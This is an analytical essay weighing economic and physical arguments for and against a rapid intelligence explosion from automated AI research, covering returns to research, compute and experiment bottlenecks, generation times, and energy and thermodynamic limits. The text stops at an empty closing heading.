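Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how fast progress could become after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the difference is 0.39. Each doubling of A raises the pace by about 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold improvement in efficiency. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of the current doubling time.

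The doublings add up to about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If 4.5 months is today's doubling time, the growth equation gives 15 months instead, because the pace already rises during the first doubling. The calculation assumes that r stays at its historical level and that nothing else holds progress back.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right, even though the two exponents are hard to estimate separately from the data. But the five-week calculation depends on the difference between the exponents. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio would shrink the difference to about 0.28 and lengthen the wait from 15 months to 21. Progress would still accelerate after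 that correction, but not if r were below 1.

In another respect the calculation may be too cautious, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, every day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. If one such run equals a day of a researcher's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. This assumes that AI of expert ability would need no more computing power than today's systems.

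Full automation could therefore cause a sudden jump in pace before any further acceleration. Forethought roughly guesses that efficiency would double every month or two instead of every six months. In the growth equation, the time an acceleration takes is proportional to the first doubling time, so if the first doubling took about a month, the next tenfold acceleration would take a little over three months instead of 15.

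A fading loop would also be more dangerous if it started faster. With r at 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, efficiency would still grow about thirtyfold in slightly less than a year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to the current yearly gain in AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined, but it would start with systems already able to automate AI research.

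### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work. They define self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI can accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. AI could reach this point without doing all the work, but even full automation doesn't guarantee it, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI research labour grew.

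Their condition multiplies the strengths of three links in the loop. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs if the product is above 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

The return to research is r again, but here it covers people and computing power together. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how algorithms affect capabilities, and assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. On past trends, gaining one index point takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute.

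Suppose a company gains one index point by improving its algorithms by 15 percent. The next ideas are harder to find, and with a return to research of 1, the company needs 15 percent more research effort to maintain its pace. If AI that is one point better adds more than 15 percent to research effort, the pace rises by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

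The best available estimate is that each point raises productivity by about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably further below the threshold.

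METR (2026) compares this survey with another that reported only about a twofold gain, which would lower the result to about 4 percent per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a gain of roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported gains of about 12 times, but these reports do not show whether the threshold was reached, because they concern personal speedup and newer models that score higher on the index.

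The 9 percent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) supports this with data suggesting that newer models materially speed up software developers, whereas early 2025 models slowed experienced ones down. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would have been worth about 17 percent, slightly more than the threshold requires. This is only an illustration, and it takes the fourfold report at face value, but it shows that the gain could have crossed the threshold recently even though the average is below it.

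The threshold could easily be higher or lower. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about 3 to 10 times a year. Using 10 instead of 3, with nothing else changed, would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would push the return back down. No public figures show how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

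### Why both results can be right

Chan and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is today. In that future, a 1 percent gain in efficiency would add 1 percent more research labour. If the 9 percent figure is right, the same gain now adds only about 0.6 percent more research effort, because people still do part of the work and AI cannot yet replace them. Even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself today, it could become strong enough as AI takes over more of the research.

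If r were 1.39, the average used in the five-week calculation, the loop would start to sustain itself and accelerate once that 0.6 rose to about 0.72, well before full automation. If r were only 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, full automation in the simple model would produce steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. The two results are compatible, but how soon the first could follow from the second depends on r, which nobody has measured well.

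An acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could cause "growth spurts". For example, if the low-level code that performs a model's calculations already uses a chip at half its theoretical efficiency, AI can at most double the code's speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

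The improvement could also be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as speeding up a training program, but improve much less at work that is harder to check. The loop needs only the abilities that help AI research, so it could run for some time without transforming the rest of the economy. Catastrophe would probably require broader abilities, although Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover a learning method that spread quickly to other kinds of work.

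A software loop that would fade on its own might not fade if better chips and more investment also feed into it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several areas of research that help one another, along with an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. This can happen even if there are tasks that AI cannot yet do, but only if automation reaches them fast enough.

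## What slows the loop: experiments, waiting time and tasks that resist automation

The estimate that a year's progress could shrink to five weeks assumes that only the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows research. But AI researchers would also need computers for their experiments, people might still do some tasks, and training a new model takes months. Any of these could slow the self-improvement loop even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

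### Experiments need computers

Researchers test most new ideas by training models and measuring how well they perform. This takes chips, which are scarce and could become scarcer if electricity runs short. If AI suddenly multiplied a company's research labour a hundredfold, the company would still have the same number of chips for experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Labour can substitute for chips if researchers design better experiments and skip the hopeless ones. The two are complements if every good idea must eventually pass a large and expensive test. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If labour and chips start out equally important, and only labour grows, total research effort grows by these factors:

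| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, which at σ = 0.5 is only twice the original effort. The software loop could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which seems implausible.

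Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. Their estimate of σ is 2.58.

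Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the leading models grow, a test at close to full size needs more chips, so progress may depend on how many such tests a company can afford. The price of one of these tests rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when two inputs are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the top row of the table. If σ is zero, more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more chips. Better algorithms wouldn't help either, because a company would use them to train a more capable model on the same chips, and a test close to full size would take as many chips as before.

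Allowing for the size of the leading models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. This favours the second version, but the data behind it are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of full-size tests constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90 percent of research and development computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

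The first version is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes labour and chips complements. Because 0.89 is close to 1, research effort could still grow roughly 300-fold before reaching its ceiling, if labour and chips started out equally important. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A proper test would involve randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

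### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers may not need to run experiments on full-size models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many.

That would make research faster, but Whitfill and Wu note that such a fixed gain doesn't change whether the loop explodes. To permanently overcome a shortage of full-size tests, AI would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

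There is some evidence that AI models are improving at a related skill, which is using good judgement in place of extra computing power. In the TasteVal study, the leading models need less and less computing time to match the best human experts. But each experiment fitted on a single chip, so the study can't show whether the same judgement would work for models that need many thousands of chips.

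Some improvements also barely show up in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models. An AI that could run only small experiments might miss many of the best ideas, or find them but lack the chips to benefit from them. But companies may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for and found other kinds.

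I would expect a shortage of chips to slow a software explosion, but the evidence doesn't show that it would prevent one.

### Tasks that stay slow

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If f is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster it goes, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

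If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project a hundred times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain. The project then takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would go only ten times faster. Automating another 5 hours of work at the same hundredfold speed would help much more, raising the speedup from nine to about 17.

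Claude completed an estimated 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August. If that share had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed, the work overall would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the other 74 percent, so the real gain could be larger.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs every task in fixed proportions, but researchers can often run more low-cost experiments when careful planning is the slow part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this kind of substitution. With the flexibility it assumes and unlimited computing power, automating 90 percent of tasks could raise research capacity about 370-fold, instead of the tenfold increase under Amdahl's law. Progress would rise less than capacity because ideas get harder to find.

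Tadepalli also separates two kinds of improvement that the growth equation treats as one: efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, and capability, which lets AI do a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

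Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, which must be above 1:

- For capability, the estimate is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons.
- For efficiency, it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. In 80 percent of the simulations, the efficiency figure is the lower of the two, so tasks that resist automation usually aren't what stops the loop. The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

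These figures depend on Tadepalli's assumption that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking towards zero, at a rate inferred from software and research tasks with known human completion times. That assumption would fail if AI never learned to choose good research questions. The calculation also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training, so the 49 percent doesn't account for the shortage that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

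A lack of training data could delay the automation of some tasks. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn partly from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Much of AI research has the same advantage, but biology often doesn't, because experiments on living cells can be slow, expensive and noisy.

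### Automating several fields at once

When a shortage of chips slows software research, better chip design can relieve the shortage, and better software then speeds up chip design. The network model of Davidson and colleagues includes this kind of feedback.

Two loops that would each fade on their own can combine into an explosive one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent advance in software raises the speed of further software progress by 0.7 percent. On its own that loop fades, because speed must rise by at least 1 percent to maintain the percentage growth rate. Suppose also that chip research behaves the same way, and that a 1 percent advance in either field adds 0.4 percent to the speed of the other. When both fields advance by 1 percent, each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so their growth rates rise.

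This is why a little automation outside software was enough to make growth explosive in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. The result depends on how fast automation reaches the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would delay the rest.

Forethought thinks that a software explosion could produce far more advanced systems within months on existing chips, whereas in the simulation growth takes up to six years to become infinite. If software needs help from other fields, people would probably have years rather than months to notice what was happening.

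### Work that cannot be split up

Adding researchers helps only if they can work at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

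AI research has the same problem. A training run consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily finish any of them sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. They would be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, because they could start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

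Jones's equation allows for wasted effort, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell thinks there is a ceiling at any given moment on how much extra researchers can speed up progress, and that better tools can raise it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual results still hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or turn into steady exponential growth. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but considers the usual evidence for one incomplete. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, although researchers could give ever larger teams of AI agents the same problem and see when extra agents stop helping.

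### Every round takes time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small advance immediately sped up the next. But AI has to finish an improvement before it can use it, which is why Ord emphasizes the generation time.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published much the same runaway calculation as Yudkowsky's in 1985. In his version, computer speed doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in half a year and so on, and these periods add up to 4 years.

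Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, about the length of a large training run. The first four rounds take just as long as before, but then they stop getting shorter:

| Time | Speed if rounds keep halving | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | no value | 512 |
| 6 years | no value | 8,192 |

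Speed now grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year, instead of becoming infinite. Before AI took over, speed doubled every two years, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year.

By Ord's singularity theorem, growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Shortening the rounds isn't always enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total length is infinite. Only finitely many rounds then fit into any finite period, so growth can't reach infinity in that time, however much each round achieves. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 years, their total length is finite, and growth reaches infinity even if the improvements are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

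In the table, a minimum generation time leads to ordinary exponential growth because every round doubles the speed. If each round instead brought a bigger proportional gain than the last, growth would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite. A rising growth rate therefore doesn't mean that growth is about to become infinite. For example, if capability grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and still finite at every later date.

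Some rounds are much shorter than three months. A company can keep improving a finished model with further training, or rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, which might take seconds. Ord expects these short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the model changes. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, by contrast, could take decades. More efficient training could also shorten the long runs, but a company that uses its efficiency gains to finish sooner can't also use them to train a more capable model.

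Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might therefore go through several phases. At first people do the research and progress is exponential, as it has been so far. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again but much faster. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit, which could be well below the highest intelligence possible.

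A minimum generation time therefore rules out a literal infinity, but not an intelligence explosion. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous even if it sped up progress tenfold and no further. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of new capabilities, while safety research, company decisions and governments might not speed up nearly as much. In Amdahl's example, research goes almost ten times faster even though people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed.

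## What physics allows: energy and the limits of computation

An intelligence explosion could not continue forever, because every computation uses some energy and the supply of energy is finite. A system that becomes more intelligent by computing more must eventually level off, however clever it is, because the laws of thermodynamics apply to every design.

A forum user called hippke worked out a version of this objection in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*. It rests on two assumptions:

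1. Each computing operation has a minimum energy cost that nobody will find a practical way around.
2. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Finishing a calculation in half the time takes more than twice the energy, extra copies of an AI don't speed up most work in proportion, and algorithms can improve only so far.

hippke gave the first assumption a 90 percent chance of being true and the second about 80 percent, which makes 72 percent for both if they are independent. As an illustration, hippke imagined an AI that scores 200 points for intelligence and runs on one kilowatt. A few more points might take ten kilowatts. Exponential growth would then probably break down before it reached a singularity.

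Some historical evidence supports the second assumption. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which condenses an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, lists chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction among the tasks where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

### A ceiling need not be low

Several people replied to hippke that the conclusion doesn't follow even if both assumptions are true, because they imply only that growth stops at some point, not that it stops early. One commenter would still call it a singularity if AI left human intelligence far behind within a week and then leveled off after ten more doublings. Others saw no reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit, since evolution selected for other traits besides intelligence.

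hippke answered that nobody knows. Human IQs run from about 50 to 200, and the scale might continue a thousand times higher or level off at 210. That is the real disagreement, and the energy argument doesn't settle it. A commenter made the same complaint about another forum post, *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, which argues that any exponential process in a finite space must level off. The commenter accepted that limits exist but found no strong argument about how far or how fast AI could go before reaching them.

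Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turned the energy objection into a theorem. In their model, capability I can grow no faster than this:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) · φ

Lowercase φ (phi) is the upper limit on how fast the computers can process information. It depends on the power supply, the temperature and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Capital Φ describes how much more improvement a system gets from the same amount of processing as it becomes more capable. If the power supply is limited and Φ(I) grows no faster than capability, I, then capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

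The condition on Φ is essential because if Φ(I) grew like I², each joule would produce more improvement than the last, and capability could become infinite even on a fixed power supply. The threshold is much the same as p = 1 in the growth equation.

Even where the theorem applies, it rules out very little. If Φ(I) equals I, capability could still double every year on the same power supply, growing about a thousandfold in ten years. Jafari and colleagues also describe a case with rapidly growing investment in which capability outgrows every exponential without becoming infinite. A system can be dangerous without being infinitely capable, so meeting their conditions does not show that it is safe, although they present the conditions as a way to "certify safety".

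### Power, chips and algorithms

To find out where the ceiling is, it helps to separate the things that can grow:

effective compute per second = power × operations per joule × algorithmic efficiency

Power is the number of joules the computers use each second, so multiplying it by operations per joule gives the number of operations per second. Algorithmic efficiency adjusts for how much each operation achieves. Physics sets firm bounds on power and on operations per joule, but hardly constrains algorithmic efficiency.

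Thermodynamics limits how many operations a computer can perform per joule, but it doesn't determine how many operations a task needs. For example, sorting a list of a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. A good sorting method needs about 20 million, which is 25,000 times fewer, on the same chip and with the same energy per comparison.

*From AGI to ASI* breaks down recent growth in a similar way, but in terms of money instead of energy. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, computing per dollar about 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year. If power and chips stayed the same while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would still grow about 59,000-fold in ten years. Thermodynamics alone would not slow algorithmic progress, though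 a shortage of chips for experiments might well do so.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. Imagine storing one bit as a single gas molecule that sits in either the left or the right half of a box. To erase the bit, you have to force the molecule into the left half, wherever it started. That compresses a one-molecule gas to half its volume, and the work you put in escapes as heat. The least work this can take is:

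E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that the limit applies to any computer that erases information, including one running a language model. A colder computer would have a lower limit, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

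Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this limit into FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation. One joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases about 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. Rounding to 10 erasures per FLOP gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

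Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly three million times short of the limit. Even if efficiency has tripled since then, chips would still be about a million times short.

hippke's estimate of the minimum cost was far too high. It came to about one euro per 10²² FLOP, and a commenter objected that this figure reflected current technology instead of fundamental physics. If electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, one euro at Landauer's limit would pay for about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50,000 times as many.

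Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary adder replaces two numbers with their sum, which loses information because many pairs have the same sum. A reversible adder keeps one of the original numbers alongside the sum, so the other can always be recovered. A whole program can work this way if it runs forwards, copies out its answer and then runs backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. This takes extra steps and memory, and the machine has to run slowly to waste little energy. Correcting errors also requires erasing bits. Hippke may be right that nobody will make reversible computing practical, but current chips are so far above Landauer's limit that this would do little to support the energy objection.

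### The comparison with a brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts a single modern AI chip at more than 1,000. The brain shows that physics allows general intelligence on 20 watts, so the gap suggests that energy needs won't stop machine intelligence from going far, although people sometimes take it as a sign that they will.

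A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours of energy by the age of 20. One of hippke's critics argued that training an equally intelligent machine therefore can't require more energy than that. The critic estimated that this energy would cost $30 or less, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost about $350, which is still trivial.

hippke objected that the brain also benefits from millions of years of evolution, which used a great deal of energy to produce the roughly 700 megabytes of information in human DNA. The critic replied that writing that much data need take only about 6 picojoules. At Landauer's limit the figure is nearer 16, but either amount is negligible. That answers the question of what physics requires. However, hippke's point still matters in practice, because somebody has to find the right 700 megabytes, and the search could be very expensive.

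Forethought estimates that the learning a person does in a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing this by the energy a brain uses in 20 years gives about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. By this estimate, the brain is only about eight times as efficient as chips were in early 2025, and nearly 400,000 times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Nobody knows how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to, so these figures could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

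The larger gap is in how many operations learning takes. Forethought assumed that AI as capable as the best humans would first need about 10²⁹ FLOP of training. On the 2025 chips, this would use nearly 3 terawatt-hours, about 800,000 times as much energy as a brain uses by age 20. The chips' lower efficiency accounts for a factor of 8, and the larger number of operations for the remaining factor of 100,000. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the brain's advantage comes from how it learns, and better algorithms could give a machine much of that advantage.

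A computer as capable as a brain but 10,000 times less energy-efficient would draw 200 kilowatts. At an ordinary electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $20 an hour to run. That is more than most minimum wages, although another commenter claimed it would be less than the minimum wage in many countries. A computer 1,000 times less efficient than a brain would cost $2 an hour.

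### How much room is left

Forethought estimated how far each factor could grow before reaching physical limits, leaving aside laws, wars and other human obstacles:

| What improves | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 12 (9 to 15) | comparison with human learning |
| Operations per joule | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
| Power, from sunlight on Earth | about 5 | available sunlight |
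| Power, from the whole Sun | about 9 more | the Sun's total output |

Better software alone could therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Better chips could bring the total to 18 orders of magnitude, using all the power available on Earth could bring it to 23, and using all the Sun's power could bring it to 32. The summary of the companion paper by Davidson and colleagues gives 13 for software, but its main text gives 12.

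The figure for chips has the firmest basis, but it could be too low if reversible computing works, or too high if engineers can't get close to Landauer's limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware. With the current kind of chip technology, Forethought expects only about two orders of magnitude of improvement, based on Epoch AI's estimate that there is room for a 200-fold gain.

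The figure for power on Earth starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1 to 0.3 percent in early 2025. Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar panels could multiply the world's energy supply by 3,000. This is physically possible, but the world now uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and 3,000 times that equals about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Collecting that much would leave much less for crops and forests. Collecting the Sun's whole output is also physically possible, but irrelevant to the next few decades.

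The estimate for software is the weakest, although software contributes the most to the total. About 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude come from matching the brain's learning efficiency. Forethought assumed that the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation than the first AI to match the best humans would need. It made that assumption before GPT-6 came out, simply by extrapolating the growth in training computation between earlier models. If 10²⁶ FLOP were enough to train such an AI, matching the brain would add 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

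The other 7 orders of magnitude come from improving on the brain. Forethought expects this improvement because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor, and evolution searched blindly for a design that also had to meet the needs of a body. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they don't establish a factor of ten million, and Forethought's own range for this part is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. However, the estimate covers only training efficiency and leaves out other software gains.

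If intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, as Hippke assumed, these huge increases matter less than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by counting jumps in ability like those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. On that basis, better software could produce about four more jumps, better chips two, and more power two on Earth or five with the whole Sun. A 10²³-fold increase in effective compute would therefore produce seven or eight jumps, if the pattern continues that far. All of them would take AI beyond human ability, since Forethought counts from the first AI to match the best humans.

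Davidson and colleagues also think that effective compute, at its fastest, could conceivably double about every day, compared with every three months recently. Some improvements to finished models might take only a day to make and test. For hardware, they note that fruit fly populations can double in about a day, so small brains can evidently be copied that quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and they don't claim that factories could copy computer chips as fast.

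### Waste heat

All the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the planet can shed heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, getting rid of this heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and money. Nuclear and fossil power add new heat, while solar and wind power redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

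Zhu and Zhu don't say how much heat would be too much, but we can make a rough estimate. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Adding 1 percent to that would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, not counting further warming from melting ice and other feedbacks. That 1 percent is about 60 times the world's present energy use, and more than 100,000 times what AI used in early 2025. If AI's power use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 17 years.

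Waste heat is a limit that exponential growth could reach within decades. Zhu and Zhu also think the climate might shift abruptly instead of warming gradually, which would lower the limit. Moving the computers into space would protect the Earth, but they would be difficult to cool because a vacuum is a good insulator. A gigawatt data centre there would need radiators covering several square kilometres. These limits would not affect an intelligence explosion driven by better software on existing computers, because those computers would produce hardly any more heat than they do now.

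### Whether chips have already stopped improving

In theory chips could become a million times more efficient, but progress might stop long before that. Dettmers (2025), a computer scientist known for methods that let AI models run on less hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that it has largely stopped already. He points out that a chip must move data as well as calculate, and that smaller transistors help much less with moving data. A chip that calculates ten times faster gains little if its memory can't keep up.

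In December 2025 Dettmers argued that AI chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as calculating with 16-bit numbers, then 8-bit and then 4-bit. He expected scaling to continue for perhaps one or two more years, because further progress would need exponentially more resources and better chips would no longer offset the cost.

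Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, disagreed. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. Better software could get several times more computation from the same hardware. Fu also noted that models at the time had been trained on older chips, so the benefits of the newest chips had yet to appear.

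Both could be right, because low utilisation partly results from the memory problem that Dettmers describes. His argument is the most serious version of the hardware objection, since Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, not to moving them. Dettmers also suggested that AI progress itself might be reaching a plateau. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have since improved about twice as fast as before is evidence against that, but it doesn't test his claims about chips, and his deadline for scaling is late 2027.

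Dettmers also thinks that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a baby with a bigger brain. If so, the limit comes from digestion, and we can't infer from it how intelligent a machine connected to a power station could become.

### Limits that come from mathematics

Computation has limits besides energy. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, considers the ultimate physical limits indisputable but obviously far away, and suggests that software might face bigger obstacles. Some problems have no general solution, however intelligent the solver, and others, such as checkers, already have a perfect one. For many hard problems, better answers probably require more hardware. Just as a squirrel can't understand its own brain, a system might become too complicated to understand itself.

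These results restrict what any intelligence could do, including a superintelligence. They don't show that AI must stop near the human level, because people face the same limits. Many of them also concern worst cases or perfect solutions. For example, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish running. But an AI improving its code only has to analyse that code, and it can try something else when the analysis fails.

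Yampolskiy also argues that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, he reasons, then the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem, so it could solve the problem all along. This is true only if "can solve" means "could solve eventually, by any route". In that sense, a child who can't read can already read Tolstoy, because she could learn to. An intelligence explosion depends on how soon a system can solve problems and what resources it needs to do so, and self-improvement can change both.

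### Where the ceiling lies

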